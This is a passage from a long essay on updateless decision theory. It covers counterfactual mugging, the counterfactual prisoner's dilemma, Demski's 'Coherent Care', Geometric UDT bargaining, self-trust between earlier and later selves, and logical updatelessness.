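He analysed the transparent boxes in the same way. In his version, the small box holds $1,000, and the big one holds $10,000 only if the predictor expects the person to leave the small box behind, whatever they see. Before looking, the person cares about all their possible selves in proportion to their probabilities. If they look and see that the big box is empty, they stop caring about the selves who see a full one. If they want money only for themselves, they then have a good case for taking the $1,000. An EDT agent could avoid this problem by not looking.

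If the two copies in different cities want the money in order to do good, they needn't conflict, because each would happily give up $1 so that the other could donate $2. In the single city, where the bell either rings or doesn't, an altruist has to decide whether people in the world where the bell stayed silent still matter. Christiano thinks minds could differ on this without being irrational. His own altruistic preferences still roughly cover such worlds, partly because he isn't certain that ours is the real one, but his selfish preferences don't. He is tentatively comfortable with using UDT, even though he sees no strong argument that a selfish person should leave the small box.

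On this account, the number of agents in a counterfactual mugging depends on what the person values. A selfish person becomes two agents when the coin lands, while an altruist who still cares about the people in the heads world remains one agent and will hand over the $100 so that those people can have the $10,000.

Wei Dai asked whether the earlier Paul, if he had the technology, should alter his own brain so that both copies went on caring about each other. Christiano thought he should, because someone whose preferences are about to turn into either A or B at random would do better with a suitable mixture of the two, and Paul's existing preferences are already such a mixture. Another commenter was uneasy about fixing the values of one's future selves, since this looks a lot like brainwashing if they really are distinct agents. Christiano broadly agreed that we should respect other selves'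 values, but considered this an unusually clear exception because the existing preferences are a reasonable compromise among all the possible later selves.

In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, part of an interview with Robert Wiblin, Christiano agrees that the dispute over updatelessness is largely semantic. That seems right about whether to call an updateless decision-maker one agent, but it is harder to accept for the person who sees the coin land tails and still has to decide whether to hand over the money.

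### A prisoner's dilemma between heads and tails

All these arguments allow the person on tails to stop caring about the person on heads. Chris Leong and cousin_it independently thought of a game in which ignoring the other side of the coin costs money however it lands. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 whether it lands heads or tails. It then pays $10,000 if it predicted that the person would have paid had the coin landed the other way. There are four policies:

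| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

If we treat the person on heads and the person on tails as two players, this is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, except that only one of the players will ever exist. Each saves $100 by refusing, whatever the other would do, but if both would refuse, each misses out on $9,900.

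The charge of circularity is much weaker here. The person before the toss, the person on heads and the person on tails all do better under a policy of paying than under one of refusing, so we can compare these two policies without deciding whose standpoint to adopt. Oesterheld's problem remains in another form, since a CDT agent will say that once Omega has made its prediction, everyone who pays would have been $100 richer if they had refused.

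Leong later sharpened the game in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega predicts what the person would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. Then it explains everything and asks for $1. If Omega predicted that the person would have refused, it inflicts $1 million in damage. One commenter wasn't worried, because "every route to me getting punished goes through my non-existent alter". Another replied that the envelope and the prediction inside it are real. Omega based that prediction on the same decision process that is now producing the refusal, so someone who refuses on these grounds should expect to be punished.

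(A third commenter pointed out that Leong had turned a bribe into a threat, and that some people think we should give in only to bribes, because giving in to threats encourages more of them. Leong answered by stipulating that nobody would ever find out and that Omega would never do it again.)

One critic told Leong that someone who pays in this game doesn't also have to pay in a counterfactual mugging, and Leong agreed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the person who pays stands to gain, because their choice is closely linked to what they would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and Omega rewards them for that in the actual world. They can reason as the psychological twins do, without caring about the self who doesn't exist, whereas helping that self is the only reason to pay in the mugging.

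After seeing tails, an EDT agent updates and cares only about the money it will actually receive. It still doesn't know what Omega predicted it would do on heads, and its own choice is evidence about that. In the original game, it pays if doing so raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. In the refined game, an increase of one in a million is enough. In the mugging, it knows that no reward is coming and keeps its $100. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post described a time-slice version of FDT that would also refuse to pay in the mugging, but would take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem because its choice is linked to the prediction. By the same reasoning, it should pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma.

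Leong suggested repairing this by having Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. The two situations would no longer be mirror images, so the agent couldn't assume that it would act the same way in both and might have to compare whole policies. This probably makes little difference, because both sums are tiny next to $10,000 and the same reasoning leads to paying on either side. An EDT agent on tails would pay if doing so raised the probability that it pays on heads by just over two percentage points.

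Leong was challenging the principle that after making an observation, you stop caring about the worlds where it turned out differently. Scott Garrabrant finds this principle in every argument for expected utility theory. The game refutes the stronger idea that we can leave those worlds out of our reasoning. What the person on heads would have done determines what Omega does to the person on tails, so even a perfectly selfish person on tails needs to think about it. The game doesn't refute the original principle, because an agent can stop caring about those worlds and still pay.

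Leong claimed more modestly, in the comments on *You're not one you*, that the game limits how far we can think of ourselves as disconnected from agents in other branches, and accepted that we could still model them as independent agents whose choices are linked. On that model, Clare still has no reason to pay if she cares only about herself, because nothing Bob would do on heads can affect how much money she has on tails.

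## The case for one agent with a shared purpose

One way to excuse someone who keeps the money on tails is to divide the person who meets Omega into Alice, Bob and Clare. A milder way is to treat the person as one agent but say that CDT and EDT are for judging actions, while UDT is for judging policies. On this view, somebody could have the best possible policy and still act irrationally whenever they carried it out. Demski calls this view compatibilist, and his reasons for rejecting it together support treating the person as one agent.

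### Judging actions and judging policies

MacAskill proposed a version of the view at the end of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A moral theory can evaluate characters, motives and sets of rules as well as acts. MacAskill suggested judging all of these by their expected value as CDT calculates it, and called the result Global CDT. Under Global CDT, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, perhaps because other people can tell what sort of person they are dealing with.

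MacAskill also distinguished the standard for success from the method of achieving it. Checkmate decides who wins at chess, but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as valuing rooks above bishops, than by thinking only about checkmate. He read Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly recommending a method, whereas CDT and EDT set a standard for acts, so FDT was "not playing the same game". According to Demski, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann similarly thinks that UDT just applies EDT's test to policies, so its answers naturally differ from EDT's because the question is different.

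Cole Wyeth's *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* distinguishes three kinds of theory. Action theory looks for the best action and treats the chooser as separate from the rest of the universe. Policy theory looks for the best policy when people or things may respond to the policy itself, as when someone can tell that their spouse is dishonest. Agent theory looks for the best thing to build, given that it will be a physical part of the world. Wyeth classes CDT as action theory, FDT as policy theory and EDT as sometimes one and sometimes the other, so he thinks the debate between CDT and EDT looks silly. In a sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth accepts that FDT is correct within its domain but considers that domain very narrow.

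Wyeth's scheme supports compatibilism less than it seems to. It ranks the three kinds of theory, with action theory as the most simplified, and uses agent theory to resolve conflicts between the other two. A simplified theory can go wrong when it omits something that matters. In Newcomb's problem, action theory omits the predictor's knowledge of the agent's policy, and that knowledge determines whether the opaque box contains the million dollars.

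A more direct objection is that the theories still disagree when both are applied to acts or both to policies, so the difference between acts and policies can't be the only source of their disagreement. In counterfactual mugging, someone who has updated on tails values paying at −$100, whether they evaluate the single act or the whole policy. Evaluated from before the toss, the single act is worth $4,950. The dispute is about which probabilities to use, and switching from acts to policies doesn't settle it.

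*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, published in July 2026, makes a similar point against Global CDT. If the coin is deterministic and lands tails, heads was never going to happen, so anyone who has seen tails and updated gives heads no weight, whether they are judging an act or a disposition. MacAskill could reply that we should judge a disposition from the time the person acquired it, before they knew anything about the coin. But this would return us to an ex ante standpoint, which is what defenders of UDT want.

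MacAskill gave an example of how judging by earlier probabilities can sound perverse. Suppose an agent used to think it preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has tasted both and prefers hummus. Its prior favours avocado, so it seems that an updateless agent would have to choose the sandwich it likes less. Demski replied that "choose whichever I turn out to like" is also a policy, and has a higher ex ante value than "always choose avocado". Updateful and updateless agents therefore choose the same sandwich. They can choose differently when what happens after one observation depends on what the agent would do after another, as when Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

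### Putting an agent into a problem

Demski's *Coherent Care* (27 February 2026) blames the compatibilist view partly on a poor definition of a decision problem. It describes three ways of doing decision theory: looking for the best advice, designing procedures that choose well, and trying to understand the agents we find in nature. An adviser typically begins with a decision point, which is a state of information and the actions available in it. This description doesn't include how an agent could reach that point, and some agents couldn't reach it at all.

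Demski names *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as his main inspiration. In it, Soares describes an agent that can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit the agent's brain and make it do the opposite of what it normally would, in which case it will also need $1,000 of hospital care. The problem description says the agent knows that it will take the $100 if and only if a ray hits it. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1, and the description holds true. A CDT agent takes the $100 even when no ray hits it, which makes the description false.

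Whether this problem is consistent depends on which agent faces it, and a decision point can't represent that. Demski therefore defines two more things:

- A decision procedure takes a decision point and returns an action.
- A decision problem takes a decision procedure and returns a world, which is a record of what happened, and a utility. Chance may play a part.

The problem can consult the procedure several times, about different decision points, but can't read its code. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for example, becomes a short program:

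1. Omega asks the procedure what it would do on seeing the large box full.
2. If the procedure would leave the small box, which holds $1,000, Omega puts $1 million in the large one. Otherwise Omega leaves the large box empty.
3. The procedure sees the boxes as they really are and chooses.
4. The problem returns what happened and how much money the agent won.

We can run any procedure through these steps. UDT leaves the small box and collects $1 million. CDT and EDT would take both boxes if they saw the large one full, so they find it empty and leave with $1,000. (In this version, an agent that did see an empty large box should take the $1,000. Demski's essay suggests otherwise at one point, as a commenter noticed, but his argument doesn't depend on it.)

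He then asks whether the agent is given a true description of the problem. A problem is observation-calibrated for a procedure if, when that procedure makes the choices, the beliefs that accompany each observation match the true probabilities given that observation. An observation that never occurs meets this condition automatically. The transparent-box problem is observation-calibrated for a CDT agent. The agent never actually sees a full box, so Omega can ask about one without violating the condition, and when the agent sees an empty box, the box is empty.

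The smoking lesion, another standard problem, fails the test for CDT. In this problem, smoking is enjoyable and harmless, and it is correlated with lung cancer only because a genetic lesion tends to cause both. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, that 80% of people with it smoke and 20% of people without it do, and that it raises the chance of cancer from 10% to 90%. Then 74% of smokers get cancer, compared with 26% of non-smokers. A CDT agent smokes whether or not it has the lesion, because smoking doesn't cause the cancer. In a population of CDT agents, everyone would therefore smoke and 50% would get cancer. A CDT agent that knows this can't believe that the 74% figure applies to agents like itself.

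One commenter had the opposite intuition about the two problems, arguing that an imperfect correlation leaves a smoker some freedom, while a perfect predictor makes it impossible to see a full box and take both. Demski's definition gives us a reason to disagree, because the program above can handle an agent that would take both boxes, but no population of CDT agents will produce the lesion's statistics.

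Demski concludes that we shouldn't criticise a procedure for what it would do in a problem it can't enter. He usually counts making a problem inconsistent in a procedure's favour, but not always, because a procedure could also rule out a good outcome. A LessWrong contributor illustrated the favourable case with a dinner at which Omega serves only dishes it predicts you will eat. You should be someone who refuses any dish you dislike, even though being served it would seem to prove that you will eat it.

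### One question or two

If we accept this definition, UDT and CDT are competing procedures, judged by how well they do on average in a given problem. Anyone persuaded by the charge of circularity will object that this average already favors the view of the person before the observation. Demski's definition doesn't remove that objection, but under it the compatibilist has to explain why we should begin the problem halfway through.

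Soares's correspondent tried to do so with a problem called XOR blackmail. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An accurate and honest predictor finds out whether she has them, and sends her a letter only if either she has no termites and will pay the predictor $1,000 on reading the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. She receives the letter. The correspondent thought that the best strategy at the start is never to pay, but that once the letter has arrived she should pay, because paying would mean that she has no termites.

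In MIRI's published exchange, Soares replies that she should refuse at both times. Her policy has no effect on the termites and determines only in which case the letter comes. If she would pay, it comes when the house is sound and costs her $1,000. If she would refuse, it comes when she has termites and costs her nothing extra. With a 10% chance of termites, paying costs $100,900 on average and refusing costs $100,000. EDT recommends paying, while CDT agrees with FDT that she should refuse. So updating doesn't always lead to the correspondent's answer, and a CDT agent would see no difference here between the best act and the best policy.

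The correspondent also suspected that such problems contradict themselves. Soares answered that every decision involves contradictions of this kind. A deterministic program that compares five actions will take only one, so the other four are inconsistent with its code. We write the program so that a bad choice would be inconsistent with its code.

David Lewis, who defended CDT, thought decision theory should also cover agents who don't fit their problems so neatly. He was replying to the tickle defence, which says that an EDT agent in the smoking lesion can notice its own urge to smoke. Smoking then gives it no further evidence about the lesion, so it may as well smoke. Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent would know itself well enough for this to work, but he wanted a theory that could also advise people who lack that self-knowledge. Demski considers this a reasonable aim for an adviser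 but a strange one for a designer, who wouldn't leave out self-knowledge on purpose. He admits that real agents can be badly mistaken, and would eventually like to replace calibration with guarantees about what an agent can learn over time.

A second kind of calibration is more favourable to updateful theories. It requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate whenever the problem uses its decision, even when Omega is only imagining the agent. The agent can then know only that the large box appears to be full, and must consider that it may itself be imaginary. As with the simulated person in counterfactual mugging, an updateful agent can often choose well by taking this possibility into account. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, but he says he could be persuaded that the two are equally general. If they are, he would need another reason to prefer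 observation calibration, which favours UDT.

### Advice that sets an agent against itself

Demski's last argument is meant to work under either kind of calibration. It comes from the third way of doing decision theory, which looks at agents in nature. A chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, a shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and hearts pump blood. There are exceptions, but the parts of an animal mostly serve purposes that fit together. In *Coherent Care*, Demski reasons roughly as follows:

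1. An agent is centrally a collection of related decisions with a common purpose.
2. Good advice serves the purposes of whoever receives it, so advice to such a collection shouldn't set its parts against one another.
3. Updateful advice sometimes does set them against one another.

Counterfactual mugging illustrates the third step if the person hears about the deal in advance. Before the toss, an updateful adviser would tell them to spend up to $4,950 on a device that forced them to pay on tails. After tails, the same adviser would tell them to spend up to $100 to get rid of it. The commitment proposal of July 2026 explicitly accepts this sort of conflict. It reserves the word "rational" for decision theory and describes its subject as how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

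Clare would accept the second step and still keep her dollar. If she and Alice don't share a purpose, they aren't parts of one agent, and advising Clare to refuse doesn't set an agent against itself. The second step is about how to advise a collection that already has a common purpose, so it can't show that the people before and after a coin toss share one. Demski's examples from nature don't show this either. A chinchilla's heart and teeth belong to one animal, which lives or dies as a whole, but the person on tails doesn't benefit from anything that happens to the person on heads.

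The argument is more effective against compatibilists, because they say that a single person has both the best policy and the worse act. If the policy is good *for that person*, then the person has interests that cover more than one observation, and advice to act against the policy works against those interests. MacAskill could answer that a theory of right action is only for grading acts, not for advising people to perform them. That would avoid the conflict but leave open what the person on tails should do, which is the question on which the theories were supposed to differ.

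Demski suggests one way to make the idea of conflict precise. The agent has preferences at each decision point the problem depends on. These decision points are in conflict if switching to another procedure would be better according to the agent's preferences at one or more of them and worse according to its preferences at none. Such a switch is a Pareto improvement, and a procedure is Pareto-optimal if no Pareto improvement on it exists.

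An agent that always refuses in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma fails this test. It chooses whether to pay on both heads and tails, and it would be better off either way if it always paid. In Nesov's mugging, however, the agent has a choice only after tails, when it is asked for $100. An agent that cares only about the money it can still receive prefers to refuse there, so refusing passes the test. To find a conflict, we would have to include the agent before the toss or the agent on heads, neither of whom has a choice to make.

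### Dividing up what an agent cares about

Demski's other suggestion allows a common purpose to contain some disagreement. He borrows it from *Geometric UDT*, which is about a machine superintelligence that has to learn what humans value. Suppose that humans value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and that the machine will soon find out which. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 to rainbow-lovers, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 to puppy-lovers. The expected value of each policy depends on whether people care only about their own world or also about the world in which humans turned out to have the other values:

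| Policy | They care about their own world | They care about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans in that world value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans in that world don't value | 0 | 95 |

If people care about both worlds, a UDT machine will always make rainbows, even after learning that the humans around it love puppies. *Geometric UDT* avoids this by treating the two hypotheses about human values as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the machine does what an updateful agent would do. Otherwise it picks the policy with the largest product of the two parties' gains over that fallback, which is called the Nash bargaining solution. Here the fallback gives puppy-lovers 90 and rainbow-lovers 100. Neither side can get more unless the other gets less, so both stay at the fallback. The machine gives up 5 points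 of expected value so that neither side loses everything.

A commenter thought the machine should always make rainbows, because rainbows are cheaper and people who care about both worlds have no reason to find out which one they are in. The essay's author replied that this depends on what the 50% represents. If it describes how much we care about each thing, the machine should make rainbows. If it describes our uncertainty about values we already have, always making rainbows would be a disaster for people who love puppies.

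In *Coherent Care*, Demski extends this approach to other facts. We can divide the possible worlds into groups and treat each group as a separate interest, which he calls moral uncertainty. Two ways of dividing the worlds in counterfactual mugging give different results:

| Division of the worlds | Pay | Refuse | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and tails together | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Heads and tails separately | $10,000 and −$100 | $0 and $0 | Both |

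With a single group, we get ordinary UDT, and the person pays. With two groups, paying is better for heads and refusing is better for tails, so neither policy is a Pareto improvement on the other. Demski allows such an agent to refuse, because it wants its money in the real world, and the way the coin lands is part of the question of what it cares about. (One passage in the essay describes behaviour at both extremes as updateful. The conclusion corrects this: an agent is fully updateless if it is certain what it cares about, and fully updateful if it treats every fact as a fact about what it cares about.)

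Pareto-optimality permits refusal here, but the bargaining rule in *Geometric UDT* requires it. The fallback is to refuse, which leaves both sides with nothing. Paying would give heads a gain and tails a loss, and the product of those is negative, so the agent keeps its $100. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, both sides gain if the agent always pays, so the rule requires it to pay. An agent can therefore treat heads and tails as separate interests and still do better than a CDT agent that refuses in both games. Demski's description of one extreme as fully updateful is thus a little too simple, though he says he hasn't worked out all the details.

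The bargaining rule also has a weakness. If two interests are exactly opposed, no policy can benefit both, so the product of the gains can never be positive. The rule then gives the fallback the same score as a policy that would help everyone else and leave those two no better or worse off.

Demski's compromise is close to Christiano's view that the number of agents depends on what the person values. Demski adds that the division can be a matter of degree, since an agent might divide the worlds by some facts and not by others. Under the compromise, the separate interests should also take any bargain that would benefit all of them. But this doesn't settle whether the coin is one of the facts that divide the person on tails from the person on heads. Clare and a committed altruist could both accept the compromise and still disagree about whether to pay the $100.

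### Nesov's objection

Vladimir Nesov thinks that updatelessness undermines the usual case for expected value, which depends on coherence between decisions. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple will pay for a series of trades that leaves them with the fruit they started with. Arguments like this compare what someone would do in several situations, but a UDT agent makes only one decision, its choice of a policy, so it has no other decision to be coherent with.

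According to Nesov, it doesn't help to ask what the agent would have chosen if most policies had suddenly been prohibited, because this never happens and the agent would have to update on the prohibition to respond to it. The individual actions in a policy can't supply the missing coherence either. For example, paying Omega after tails conflicts with wanting money when considered on its own, and makes sense only as part of the policy.

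If Nesov is right, the calculation that gave us $4,950 needs a new justification. An agent could choose its policy before the toss, stick to it, and rank policies by their worst result. It would refuse to pay Omega, because losing $100 is worse than losing nothing, and it would be just as updateless as an agent that pays. Another LessWrong contributor agreed that each policy offers a lottery over outcomes, and that an updateless agent can choose among these lotteries without ranking them by expected value.

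*Geometric UDT* suggests a partial answer. Complete class theorems show that any Pareto-optimal policy maximises expected value under some set of probabilities. This recovers expected value maximisation for an agent that treats heads and tails as separate interests, without relying on coherence between its decisions. But the theorems don't determine which probabilities to use. In counterfactual mugging, paying is better than refusing if heads has a weight above 1 in 101, and worse if the weight is lower. The coin's fairness suggests a weight of one half, but a person who has seen tails and cares only about themselves would give heads a weight of zero.

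Nesov still regards coherence as a natural principle that any decision theory needs to accommodate, and thinks that expected utility and updatelessness are both too incomplete to refute each other. The actions of an updateful agent must also have something in common for us to attribute them to one agent. Nesov suggests that this is a kind of shared identity, which could be the source of a consistent preference. That identity would not need to have the same scope as a single updateless decision, so the thing that has the preferences might be different from the thing that chooses the policy.

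## Why the acting agent follows the policy, and how far

Even if the thing that has the preferences can differ from the thing that chooses the policy, an agent still has to carry the policy out. On tails, that agent has $100 and knows that Omega will give nothing in return. There are three common accounts of why an updateless agent hands the money over: an earlier commitment binds it, its makers built it to run the policy, or it repeats the ex ante calculation and gets the same answer.

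An agent with no past helps distinguish these accounts. Suppose Omega tosses its coin and works out, from the design of a robot that nobody has switched on yet, what the robot would do if asked for $100. The coin lands tails. Somebody then switches the robot on, and Omega immediately explains all this and asks for the money, so the robot has had no chance to commit itself to anything beforehand.

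### Bound, built or recalculating

If only a commitment can justify paying, the robot should refuse. Ordinary commitments cover only what somebody thought of in advance, so one defender of this account recommends a single general commitment, made as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A person who did this last year will pay Omega even if they had never heard of it. The robot could make the same commitment in its first second, but Omega has already made its prediction, so applying the commitment to this case would only cost the robot $100. The defender thinks humans can ignore this problem because nobody was predicting them closely enough before they committed. That is probably true of most people, but the advice then depends on who was predicting the agent, and when.

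On this account, deferring to the policy is also a struggle. The same defender retells a story MacAskill used to argue against FDT. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box holds a real bomb, which a long-dead predictor put there because it expected the person to see the bomb and choose the right-hand box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. A policy of choosing left carries a tiny risk of burning to death, while a policy of choosing right means almost certain hours of cleaning, so the person might well have committed to the left. When they see the bomb, they weep and reach for the right-hand box, but they can't take it. They still want to live, but loyalty to their past self stops them. The defender regards it as an empirical question whether a real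 person could go through with this.

McAllister prefers the second account. *UDT agents as deontologists* starts with a builder who will receive whatever the agent earns and knows that Omega might turn up one day. This builder does best to make an agent that pays. The builder's reasons are easy to understand, but it is harder to imagine what the agent is thinking when it pays. McAllister describes three possibilities:

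- It regards all possible worlds as equally real, and sees itself as acting in all of them at once.
- It believes that only one world is actual but still cares about the others, so it is glad that Omega would have paid out on heads.
- It cares only about the actual world, and only about whether its act there is right, where "right" means scoring highest on a fixed function that its builder installed.

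McAllister develops the third, in which the agent is like a deontologist, someone who judges acts by rules rather than results. The function gives heads a weight of one half, but the agent no longer treats this as a probability. It knows the coin fell tails, pays, and is satisfied because it did the right thing. Doing the right thing is all it wants, so Omega couldn't really mug it, even by demanding utility instead of dollars.

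On this account, the robot pays if its builder chose the function without knowing how the coin would land. A builder who already knew the result was tails, and wanted the robot's money, would have built a robot that refuses to pay.

A commenter objected that any agent could be described in McAllister's way, so the description explains nothing about UDT in particular. Another imagined an agent that always takes the first option offered but reacts to the outcome as a human would, and is delighted if it happens to win a million dollars. The second objection seems more serious to me because it shows that what selects an agent's actions can differ from what the agent cares about.

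McAllister offered the view only as a way of making sense of the agent, comparing it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's practice of treating things as if they had beliefs and desires. The view gives no reason to pay if you are a person who wasn't built to run UDT.

The third account is closest to Dai's own algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which never updates explicitly or consults an earlier self. The robot can therefore do the sum for the first time after hearing that the coin landed tails, get $4,950, and pay. The sum uses the probabilities from before the toss, but the robot needn't have existed then. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport describe UDT as picking the action that an agent would have bound itself to if it had foreseen its present position, and they conclude that a UDT agent should not need commitments. Yudkowsky likewise says that an updateless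 mind never accepted that it should do what is best in the branch where it finds itself. Such a mind, unlike the person weeping in front of the bomb, has no temptation to overcome.

This account still requires the robot's prior to give heads a probability of one half. If its makers build into that prior that the coin landed tails, the robot will refuse by the same calculation. Saying that the robot defers to nobody explains how an agent without a past could pay, but it doesn't answer DiGiovanni's question of why the robot should judge by a prior it no longer believes.

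### Trusting a later self

Demski and colleagues study deference from the earlier agent's side, asking when it would leave its later selves alone. They say that an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if it wouldn't want to modify that agent, given the chance.

For UDT1.1 the proof takes a few lines. Take any policy π that involves the agent rewriting itself, and let eff(π) be a policy that produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, in the sense that only outward behaviour affects the result. Then

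E[ U | π ] = E[ U | eff(π) ],

so for every policy with self-modification there is an equally good one without it. A UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to change itself.

An updateless agent may follow its policy simply because a single calculation chose the whole policy. Some find this explanation not very satisfying, because no part of the agent is really trusting another, even if the agent repeats the calculation at each decision point. Real agents can't plan everything in advance and have to do some new thinking when they face a situation, so a useful result should allow for an earlier self that can't predict what the later one will do.

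Demski and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for UDT1, in which the agent knows only that its later choices will follow UDT1's rule. The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each act of self-modification may change only one later choice. The agent must expect its separate choices to fit together, which rules out the coordination failures that led Dai to UDT1.1. It must also value its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the best choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

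### When the later self reasons better

Garrabrant explains why this is so difficult in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). In the usual examples, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only empirical facts, such as how a coin landed. It can then choose a complete policy before learning any of those facts, and its later selves can follow it without thinking. Deferring is easy because the policy is simple and the agent understood it when choosing it.

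Now suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, which the agent can't yet calculate. To be updateless about the digit, the agent must keep acting as it would have wanted to before calculating it. But its later selves will know more mathematics, and its first self can't write down a policy that covers everything they might work out, so the first self can only choose a complicated program for them to run. A weak reasoner then hands control to a stronger one that it doesn't understand, and hopes the stronger one will keep serving its purposes. Garrabrant sees the same problem when humans try to direct a more powerful AI.

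The opposite problem also arises, because the later self has to defer to something much less competent than itself. Demski and colleagues call the prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible". They have in mind a logical inductor, a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. Its early beliefs can be almost anything, so the fact that a policy looked best then is little reason to follow it.

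Letting the agent use everything it has worked out, the obvious remedy, can make it poorer. In Gary Drescher's Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can simulate it to find out whether the opaque box holds $1 million. Whatever the agent finds, taking both boxes brings in an extra $1,000, so it takes both. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can follow this argument, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, whereas one that committed to taking only the opaque box without running the simulation could have got $1 million.

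The LessWrong contributor orthonormal made this precise in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, using agents and predictors that search for proofs. One of each pair reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and can search without limit. The other reasons in ZFC, a stronger system that can prove Peano arithmetic is sound, but can search only for proofs up to a certain length.

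| Agent | Predictor | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger axioms, limited search | Weaker axioms, unlimited search | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Weaker axioms, unlimited search | Stronger axioms, limited search | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent can prove that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the agent takes one box. In the second, the agent can work out what the predictor does but can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. A commenter pointed out that taking both boxes might be correct for an agent with no grounds for trusting the predictor. The second agent therefore lacks a reason to trust the predictor as well as knowing too much, so the example doesn't show that knowledge alone does harm.

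*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a bargaining game that raises a similar difficulty. A human and a UDT agent each name a number from 0 to 10. If the total is no more than 10, each receives the number they named, and otherwise both get nothing. The human knows that the agent can simulate them, and names 9. The agent predicts this and names 1. One reader asked why the agent wouldn't be the kind of agent that always names 5, since a human who knew this would have no reason to name 9. This would work only if the agent settled on 5 without first using its simulation of the human, and the human could tell that it had done so.

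Nesov suggested that the agent facing Drescher's predictor could decide quickly, with a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor could follow its reasoning. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) turns this sort of idea into a procedure:

1. Run a logical inductor for a short time.
2. Use its rough beliefs to choose a policy for responding to whatever it will believe later.
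3. Run it for much longer, and apply the policy to its improved beliefs.

In Drescher's problem, the early reasoner doesn't yet know what the predictor will do. It can see that the predictor will be able to repeat this short calculation, so it picks the policy of taking one box. The procedure also pays Omega when the coin is a digit of π, as long as the digit is too hard to calculate in the first step.

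Demski called this "just a dirty trick", because the outcome depends on when the agent chooses its policy. If it chooses too early, its beliefs are chaotic, and if it chooses too late, it already knows the digit and won't pay. Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier stage of the reasoner could decide how to use the early stage. It could, but someone would then have to decide when that even earlier stage should stop.

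### Choosing whom to defer to

Nesov describes choosing how much knowledge to ignore as choosing which agent to follow. If you set aside the fact that the coin landed tails, you are in effect carrying out the decision of a different agent who knows less. Pure UDT always defers to the most ignorant agent available. This is hopeless with limited computing power, because an agent that knows almost nothing can't work out a good policy and may not even have a clear idea of what you want, so you have to ignore less.

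Nesov adds that you should pick this agent for what it is, without first looking at what it will decide. If the person on tails consulted several more ignorant versions of themselves and then followed one that let them keep the $100, they would simply be making an updateful choice in a roundabout way. This modifies the third account of deference. An ideal reasoner can repeat its original calculation and defer to nobody, but a limited one has to treat some simpler reasoner as an authority. (The simpler reasoner may also be one that other people consult, which the next section takes up.)

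Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argues that no general rule determines how much an agent should ignore. An agent whose action depends on a fact can respond well when it learns that fact, but others may exploit its response, as the human does by naming 9. Ignoring the fact prevents this kind of exploitation but may leave the agent stuck with a foolish plan. The agent has to choose between these risks in advance, using only its prior. Agents with different priors may therefore end up with incompatible plans, which is the danger in a commitment race.

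Soto also argues that a cleverer selection procedure won't help. If the procedure has the agent examine all the facts before deciding which to use, the agent is already responding to them. If not, the agent is relying on its prior again.

Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents respond to new information in whatever way their past selves would have wanted, so they should have no reason to stay ignorant. Soto agreed, and said the argument already allowed for this. A version of counterfactual mugging in *Understanding Trust* illustrates the point they agree on. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega tosses it several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. The agent stands to lose $10 or win $100.

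If Omega bases its payment on what the agent would do after seeing these particular demonstration tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the probability of the losing side is above 10/11. If Omega instead pays out with the agent's overall probability of handing over the $10 across every possible series of demonstration tosses, the agent should ignore the tosses and always pay. UDT1.1 gets both cases right, but only because its prior correctly describes how Omega works. If the prior is wrong about Omega, the agent will learn from the tosses when it shouldn't, or ignore them when it should use them. Yudkowsky's reply therefore doesn't resolve Soto's main worry.

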